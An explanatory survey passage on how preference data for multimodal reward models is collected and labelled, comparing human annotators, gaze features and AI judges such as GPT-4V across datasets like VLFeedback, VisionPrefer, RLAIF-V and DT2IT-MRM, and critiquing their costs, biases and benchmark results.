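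Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used two existing models, trained on recordings of people reading, to predict how long a typical reader would look at each word. Recording the annotators' own eye movements would have required expensive equipment and raised privacy concerns, and the reward model would still have had no recording for a new answer. One of the two models predicts total reading time for each word. The other also predicts the length of the first look, the number of looks, the share of readers who look at the word at all, and the time before the eyes move on to later text.

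For each word $i$, a small network $f$ converts the predicted gaze values $g_i$ into a vector of the same size as the word vector $e_i$. In one design, the reward model receives the sum

$$e_i + f(g_i)$$

In the other, it receives all the gaze vectors first, between two special markers, and then the ordinary word vectors. The scoring layer and the Bradley-Terry loss stay the same.

The researchers trained reward models based on Llama 3 and Mistral on two sets of human preferences, each with about 6,000 to 6,600 pairs, and averaged the results of three runs. Gaze features raised accuracy in every combination, by between 1.3 and 9.1 percentage points. The largest gain was from 53.3% to 62.4%, which the paper reports as a relative increase of 17%.

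Low baselines make the gains from gaze data harder to interpret. The largest improvements were on HelpSteer2, where reward models without gaze data scored 53% to 55% and guessing would score 50%. On RewardBench, adding gaze data raised a Mistral-based model from 41.2% to 60.5%, but that model started below chance, so it had a problem that other changes might also have fixed.

Predicted gaze contains no information about the person who voted, because the predictor $h$ computes the features $g = h(x,y)$ from only the question and answer, which the reward model already receives. The features may still help, because $h$ learned from real readers which words attract attention, and this may be hard to learn from 6,000 votes. The extra network and its parameters might also help on their own. Training with the gaze values shuffled between words would separate these explanations, but the main comparisons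 include only a baseline without gaze.

Real recordings of an annotator's eye movements over the shop photo might show whether they checked both the clock and the sign before voting, and a developer could give less weight to votes from people who looked at neither. But a long look at the clock could mean either that the annotator found the decisive evidence or that they had trouble reading it.

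## Why is preference data on images hard to collect, and can AI labels replace it?

An annotator who judges an answer about a photo has to check each claim against the photo, which takes far longer than reading the answer. To check "No, the sign says back at 3 and the clock shows 2:40", the annotator has to find and read both the sign and the clock, then do the same for the rival answer. Sun and his colleagues paid about 30 cents for each of their 10,000 votes. The MM-RLHF annotators, who scored and ranked several answers, spent over eight minutes on each question with long answers. At eight minutes each, 30,000 questions would take 4,000 hours.

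AI models can label the same material for less than a cent per question. On single questions, they agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. They do much worse on long conversations, and one model can repeat the same mistake throughout a dataset.

### Expert images, taste and privacy

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *InterMT*, told annotators to treat a question as ungradable if it exceeded their knowledge, with advanced coding, finance and physical laws as examples. This rule keeps guesses out of the data, but it also excludes the questions whose answers users are least able to check. Experts can grade these questions, but at the $250 an hour that *Multimodal RewardBench* paid, eight minutes of their time costs $33, about 110 times as much as one of Sun's votes.

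Annotators also differ in taste. In *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation*, Wu, Huang and Wei (2024) tested reward models for generated images on votes from several groups. PickScore, trained on web users' votes, predicted 70.5% of such users' votes but only 62.9% of those in the ImageReward collection. HPS v2 scored 83.3% on votes from its own collection and 65.7% on ImageReward's. The collections also differ in their prompts and image generators, and the comparison doesn't sort voters by country, so it can't show how much culture contributes. Culture could also affect judgments in the shop door example, where annotators used to exact opening hours may prefer a plain "Yes" at 3:10 and others may want the "probably".

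These differences disappear when developers pool the votes. If 60% of annotators prefer a short answer and 40% a detailed one, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the short answer scores $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ higher. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to favour the short answer for everyone.

Photos can also show people who never agreed to appear in a training set. A developer can delete a name from a text, but blurring a face may remove evidence an annotator needs, for example when the question is about someone's expression. Chen and colleagues, who took 22.8% of their source material from the web, recommend safeguards such as restricted access to the data. AI labelling doesn't solve this problem, and if the judge runs on another company's servers, the developer also has to send the photos there.

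### Conversations with several images

In most preference datasets, each example covers one question and one answer. But a user at the shop door might next ask the model to circle the opening time on the photo, and then ask, "What if I have lunch first?" The answer to that question depends on a photo from two turns earlier.

In InterMT, people judge conversations in which both sides can use text and images. Chen and colleagues began with 15,604 questions. At each turn, several models played the user and together proposed ten follow-ups, and the researchers' filters usually kept one to three. Models then wrote more than ten answers to each remaining follow-up, and the filters usually kept two to four. The models used separate tools to generate, edit or find images, because few models at the time could produce text and images together.

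With two follow-ups per turn and three answers to each, every turn multiplies the number of possible conversations by six, so one opening question leads to $6^5 = 7{,}776$ conversations after five turns. Chen and colleagues pruned the branches to 52,600 conversations in total, 42% of which had at least five turns. The conversations contain 5.3 images on average.

Thirty full-time annotators scored single turns on four criteria and whole conversations on five, producing 32,459 preference annotations. Because the user's side of each conversation was simulated, the data can't capture the annoyance of a real user who acted on a wrong answer, for example by going to a shop at the wrong time.

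People agreed with one another least on whether text and images matched across a whole conversation (80.6%) and most on the quality of the text (86.3%). The margins of error overlap, but the gap fits the larger drop in agreement that Ji and colleagues found beyond text. Chen and colleagues say that written comments raised agreement by 5 to 10 points, but their table shows gains of 1.7 to 4.6 points.

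AI judges agreed with people about 60% of the time on single turns and markedly less on whole conversations. In a separate test, five models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, chose the better of two responses 50% to 55% of the time, close to chance. Chen and colleagues conclude that models judge single turns better than conversations. The models' scores support this, with average correlations with human scores of 0.18 to 0.24 for turns and 0.09 to 0.19 for conversations, but their choices between pairs don't. AI labels could not replace people on this task in 2025, though newer models may do better.

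### VLFeedback, with GPT-4V as the annotator

AI labels looked much better on single questions. The dataset that supplied mDPO's training pairs came from *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024). An earlier version of the paper, *Silkie* (2023), called human annotation infeasible at this scale and cumbersome because the judgements are subjective.

The dataset covers 82,400 instructions about 67,000 images. At least four models, drawn at random from a pool of twelve, answered each instruction. GPT-4V then received the image, the instruction and four answers, rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, and explained its ratings. In each pair of answers, the one with the higher average rating was labelled as preferred, and ties were excluded. This produced 399,400 pairs.

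Li and colleagues put the cost at $0.004 per instruction, or about $330 for the whole dataset. They call this 1/45 of the cost of human annotation, but it is 1/125 of the 50 cents per sample that their own table lists for Sun's data, and 1/75 of Sun's original figure of 30 cents.

On 200 random comparisons, GPT-4V agreed with people 76% of the time, as often as people agreed with each other. On 200 comparisons designed to provoke unsafe answers, GPT-4V agreed with people 71% of the time, and people agreed with each other 69% of the time. Each figure has a margin of error of about six points. The dataset also includes medical images, but Li and colleagues give no separate agreement figure for them, so the 76% is little evidence that GPT-4V can stand in for a radiologist.

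Training Qwen-VL-Chat on these pairs with DPO produced Silkie. The model's score rose from 45.7 to 49.9 on MM-Vet, which tests combined abilities, and from 2.89 to 3.02 on MMHal-Bench. Its perception score on MME, a broad test of yes/no questions about images, rose from 1,439 to 1,540. When the researchers trained on the same answers but always preferred the longest one, the perception score fell to 1,334, and when they always preferred GPT-4V's own answer, it fell to 1,210. The ratings therefore contained useful information beyond length and authorship. But training the model to imitate GPT-4V's answers, without any preferences, gave 1,583 on perception and 50.7 on MM-Vet, better than Silkie on both, though it lowered scores on two tests of reasoning.

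Li and colleagues also compared AI labels with human ones, using 1,400 examples from each of VLFeedback and RLHF-V. The AI-labelled pairs improved scores on perception and MM-Vet, while the human corrections improved scores on MMHal-Bench but lowered them on MM-Vet. The human corrections targeted only hallucination, so the difference reflects the range of questions in each dataset more than who labelled them.

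### VisionPrefer, for generated images

Wu, Huang and Wei applied the same idea to images generated from text. They started with prompts that users had typed into an image generator. About 15% of these named the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% mentioned ArtStation, a website for digital artists. To reduce this bias towards one style, they had GPT-4V rewrite the prompts and used both versions. Randomly chosen generators made four images for each prompt, and GPT-4V scored each image on how well it followed the prompt and on its beauty, realism and harmlessness. The resulting dataset, VisionPrefer, has 1.2 million preference choices for 179,000 prompts.

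GPT-4V agreed with people's choices about 70% of the time on two existing collections. People agreed with each other 65.3% of the time on one and 78.1% on the other, so GPT-4V did roughly as well as another person on the first and worse on the second. A reward model trained on VisionPrefer predicted human votes with an average accuracy of 70.5% across three collections, compared with 71.3% for the best model trained on human votes.

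The researchers then used the reward model to train the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. On prompts chosen to provoke unsafe pictures, a detector flagged 4.4% of its images, compared with 21.1% and 22.3% for versions trained with two reward models based on human votes. Wu and colleagues had made harmlessness a quarter of the score, whereas the human voters may have cared more about other qualities. The lower rate therefore reflects the researchers' choice of criteria at least as much as GPT-4V's skill.

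### RLAIF-V, one claim at a time

GPT-4V was proprietary, and weaker open models struggle to rank whole answers. RLAIF-V makes their task easier by splitting each answer into claims. For example, "The sign says back at 3, and the clock shows 3:10" becomes two claims, and an open model checks each against the photo. The model may be able to tell whether the clock shows 3:10 even if it can't reliably rank two whole answers. The answer with fewer rejected claims is preferred.

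This method favours short answers. If one claim in ten is wrong, an answer with two claims has 0.2 errors on average and one with ten claims has 1.0, so the shorter answer usually wins even though both have the same error rate. The checker can also be wrong. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *DT2IT-MRM* that the limited ability of open models lowers the quality of RLAIF-V's labels.

The 83,000 pairs still work well for training, and ordinary DPO on them clearly reduced hallucination in the *RoVRM* experiments. RLAIF-V's results on reward benchmarks need more caution. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li and colleagues found that 326 of the 1,247 pairs in VL-RewardBench overlap RLAIF-V's training data. Models trained on RLAIF-V scored 80% on those pairs, compared with 60% to 64% for models not trained on it, but they had no lead on the remaining pairs. The overlap may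 also have inflated the 92.4% hallucination score that *BaseReward* reports for RLAIF-V, and therefore the apparent advantage of image preferences over text preferences.

### Errors that don't average out

The matching 76% figures suggest that GPT-4V is as good as a person, but equal agreement doesn't make the labels equally useful. By the formula given earlier for annotators who judge independently, agreement of 76% means that each person picks the better answer with probability $q = 0.86$. A majority of three people would be right with probability

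$$q^3 + 3q^2(1-q) = 0.95$$

Asking GPT-4V three times helps much less, because it tends to misread the same clock in the same way. Training also averages out random mistakes across many examples, but a reward model can learn a consistent mistake as if it were a preference. People share some biases too, so a crowd's advantage is smaller than this calculation suggests.

Some of GPT-4V's mistakes are visible in the published data. Wu and colleagues, for example, print its notes on a picture of a toy giraffe. Under realism, GPT-4V wrote that the giraffe was not dancing and that its skirt was not a ballet skirt, but under harmlessness it wrote that the giraffe was dancing in a ballet skirt.

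An AI judge's bias towards a particular style is harder to spot. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V gave its own answers an average rating of 4.70, while the next-best model averaged 3.95. GPT-4V was the strongest model in the pool, so its answers may have deserved the higher rating, but a bias towards its own style would produce the same result. The ratings for helpfulness and faithfulness also had similar distributions, which Li and colleagues think may mean that a helpful tone raised the faithfulness score. They acknowledge that GPT-4V may favour long but inaccurate answers.

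Human labels don't remove such patterns if the answers themselves contain them. Zhang and colleagues point out that the winning answers in MM-RLHF often came from the stronger models, so a reward model can learn to favor those models' style over factual accuracy.

### DT2IT-MRM, with less style to learn from

DT2IT-MRM tackles this problem when creating the pairs. For each question, one model writes all the candidate answers, so the good and bad ones share a style. GPT-5.2 receives a reference answer and scores the candidates together on six criteria, such as accuracy and completeness. If all the candidates are poor, another model writes a better one using the reference answer. If all are good, the original model answers again from a noisy copy of the image, which should produce errors in the same style.

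GPT-5.2 then scores each answer again separately, because its judgement of a group of answers can depend on their order. A pair is kept only if the same answer wins both times. If "No, it reopens at 3" beats "No, you'll have to wait" 8.2 to 7.9 in the group but loses 7.5 to 7.8 when scored separately, the pair is removed. This filter cut the dataset from 405,000 to 337,000 pairs and raised accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 75.6% to 77.7%.

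Zhang and colleagues added 133,000 pairs from human votes on generated images. The reward model receives the prompt and both images, and the candidate answers are "Image 1 is better" and "Image 2 is better". Since the images are in random order, the wording gives no clue to the winner. The model could still ignore the prompt and choose the prettier image.

Equal amounts of data from other collections gave these accuracies, in per cent.

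| Training pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF, 50,000 | 51.2 | 75.7 | 94.7 |
| New pairs, 50,000 | 75.9 | 78.0 | 77.1 |
| RLAIF-V, 83,000 | 77.9 | 71.9 | 72.4 |
| New pairs, 83,000 | 76.3 | 79.1 | 76.5 |
| VLFeedback, 317,000 | 63.4 | 74.9 | 81.8 |
| New pairs, 317,000 | 77.9 | 79.1 | 80.6 |

In the MM-RLHF row, the human-ranked pairs produced a reward model that was right 94.7% of the time on a benchmark from the same collection but barely better than guessing on VL-RewardBench. The new pairs gave more even results, but using six times as many added only 1 to 3.5 points.

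The second half of the method cleans existing datasets. Several reward models vote on each pair, and of the labels they contradict, the researchers reverse the half contradicted most strongly. Their own reward model then checks every pair. If its preference differs from the label, several vision-language models compare the answers in both orders, and a majority vote decides the label. The researchers retrain the reward model on the cleaned data and repeat the process.

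Adding five datasets without cleaning them lowered overall accuracy on the three benchmarks from 79.4% to 75.5%, while adding them after cleaning raised it to 80.5%. The final model, trained on 929,000 pairs, beat GPT-5.2, which scored 74.1%. Training LLaVA-OneVision-7B with DPO on pairs labeled by the final model raised its score from 78.7 to 84.6 on LLaVA-Bench, but only from 2.93 to 3.18 on MMHal-Bench.

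Cleaning removes real mistakes, but it can also remove minority opinions. MM-RLHF was one of the five datasets, so AI models may have overruled human rankings there. That is reasonable when the dispute is about the time on a clock, but a ranking treated as noise may be a person's honest preference when the dispute is about tone or length. Zhang and colleagues also don't test their reward model without the images, so the benchmark gains don't show that it relies on them more.

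Their rechecks of rival models cast doubt on some published scores. They report that the evaluation of R1-Reward always put the better answer first. In their own run, R1-Reward scored 50.8% on VL-RewardBench instead of 71.9%, and 53.0% on Multimodal RewardBench instead of 82.2%. Many of its outputs got stuck in loops, which may have made the new scores too low. They also found that BaseReward's three category scores average 86% when weighted by the number of pairs, which doesn't match its reported overall score of 82.2%.

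### A reward model with no human votes

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* trains a reward model without preference labels. The model learns to score a web caption above an altered copy of it, and a program can make 22,000 such pairs in ten seconds. The researchers used labelled data only to choose which layer of the frozen model to read from.

Their theory explains what such a model learns. Let $p(y \mid I,x)$ be the probability of a text $y$ among original captions for image $I$, and $q(y \mid I,x)$ its probability among the rejected ones. In an idealised version of the training, the best possible score is

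$$s^*(I,x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p(y \mid I,x)}{q(y \mid I,x)} + C$$

where $\beta$ is a scaling constant in the loss. The score is high for texts that are more typical of originals than of rejected captions, so the choice of rejected captions defines the reward.

If the rejected captions come from other photos, and 90% of both the preferred and rejected captions are accurate, accuracy multiplies $p$ and $q$ by the same factor and cancels out. The score then measures only whether the topic fits, so a caption about the shop with the wrong time can score as high as one with the right time. If each rejected caption is instead the original with one fact reversed, the correct version scores higher by $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2$ (with $\beta = 1$), even though 10% of the originals were wrong.

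This reward model judged benchmark pairs well but didn't help choose captions. When a captioning model wrote sixteen captions of a photo, the one the reward model picked contained false objects about as often as the captioning model's default caption. The reward model had learned to detect edits rather than the mistakes a captioning model makes by itself.

Li and colleagues therefore retrained the scoring layer on 3,462 pairs of the captioning models' own outputs, which automatic checks had labelled right or wrong. When the new layer chose among sixteen captions, the share with a false object fell by 5.1 CHAIR points, from about 37% to 32%. Perfect choices would have lowered it to about 8%. Although the new layer reduced hallucination in practice, its accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell from 67.9% to 61.5%, and on that benchmark's hallucination pairs from 76.9% to 68.8%.

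The abstract's claim that scores fell on every reward benchmark is overstated. Accuracy on the reasoning part of Multimodal RewardBench 2 rose slightly, from 53.3% to 53.9%, and a 4-billion-parameter version that continued from the earlier scoring layer rose from 68.0% to 69.0% on VL-RewardBench. CHAIR supplied both the training labels for captions and the final measure of hallucination, so the fall in hallucination shows only that the chosen captions named fewer absent objects from CHAIR's list. It does not show that they were more accurate overall or equally informative.

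Training the captioning model itself with DPO, on pairs chosen by the earlier reward model, reduced the share of captions with a false object from 44.6% to 39.0%. Picking the winner of each pair at random still reduced it to 41.2%, so about three-fifths of the improvement didn't depend on the labels.

Reward benchmarks may mislead because they contain other models' answers, while a developer needs to choose among the outputs of one particular model. Their scores also depend on habits unrelated to the image. On the safety and bias questions of Multimodal RewardBench, the 2-billion-parameter version, which tended to score short answers higher, got 99.8%. The 8-billion version had nearly the same training but tended to favor long answers, and it got 18.7%. A developer would learn more by testing a reward model on the outputs of the model it will train.

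Each of these reward models learns something narrower than general human preferences. One trained on altered captions learns what distinguishes web captions from edited copies, one trained on CHAIR's labels learns a list of 80 objects, and one trained on VLFeedback learns GPT-4V's interpretation of three criteria that researchers wrote. Whose judgement the model learns hardly matters for a visible fact, such as the time on the clock, as long as the judge reads it correctly. It matters a great deal for length, tone or beauty, where an automatic check can't replace asking the people who will use the model.

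### The same answers with different photos

Most of these comparisons change the questions, answers and judges at once. A cleaner design would keep the question and both answers fixed and change only the photo. One group of annotators would choose between "No, you'll have to wait" and "Yes, go ahead" with the clock in the photo at 2:40, and a different group would choose with it at 3:10, so that nobody sees the change. AI judges would get the same material. A third photo, with different lighting but the same time, would show how often verdicts change when nothing relevant has changed.

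Among the human-labelled datasets, MM-RLHF comes closest to comparing the same answers to the same question across different images. It kept questions that were repeated for different images, but the models wrote new answers for each image. If the answers were fixed and the better one depended on the image, a judge that ignored the image would give the same verdict both times and never get both right. People who were right 86% of the time on each image, independently, would get both right 74% of the time.

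Developers could also train one reward model on the people's votes and another on the AI judge's. Both models would use the same photos, questions and answers, so any consistent difference between them would come from the labels. A test with 400 questions would measure the share of questions with both verdicts right to within about five percentage points. With two photos per question and three annotators per photo, the test would need 2,400 votes, which would cost $720 at Sun's price of 30 cents each.
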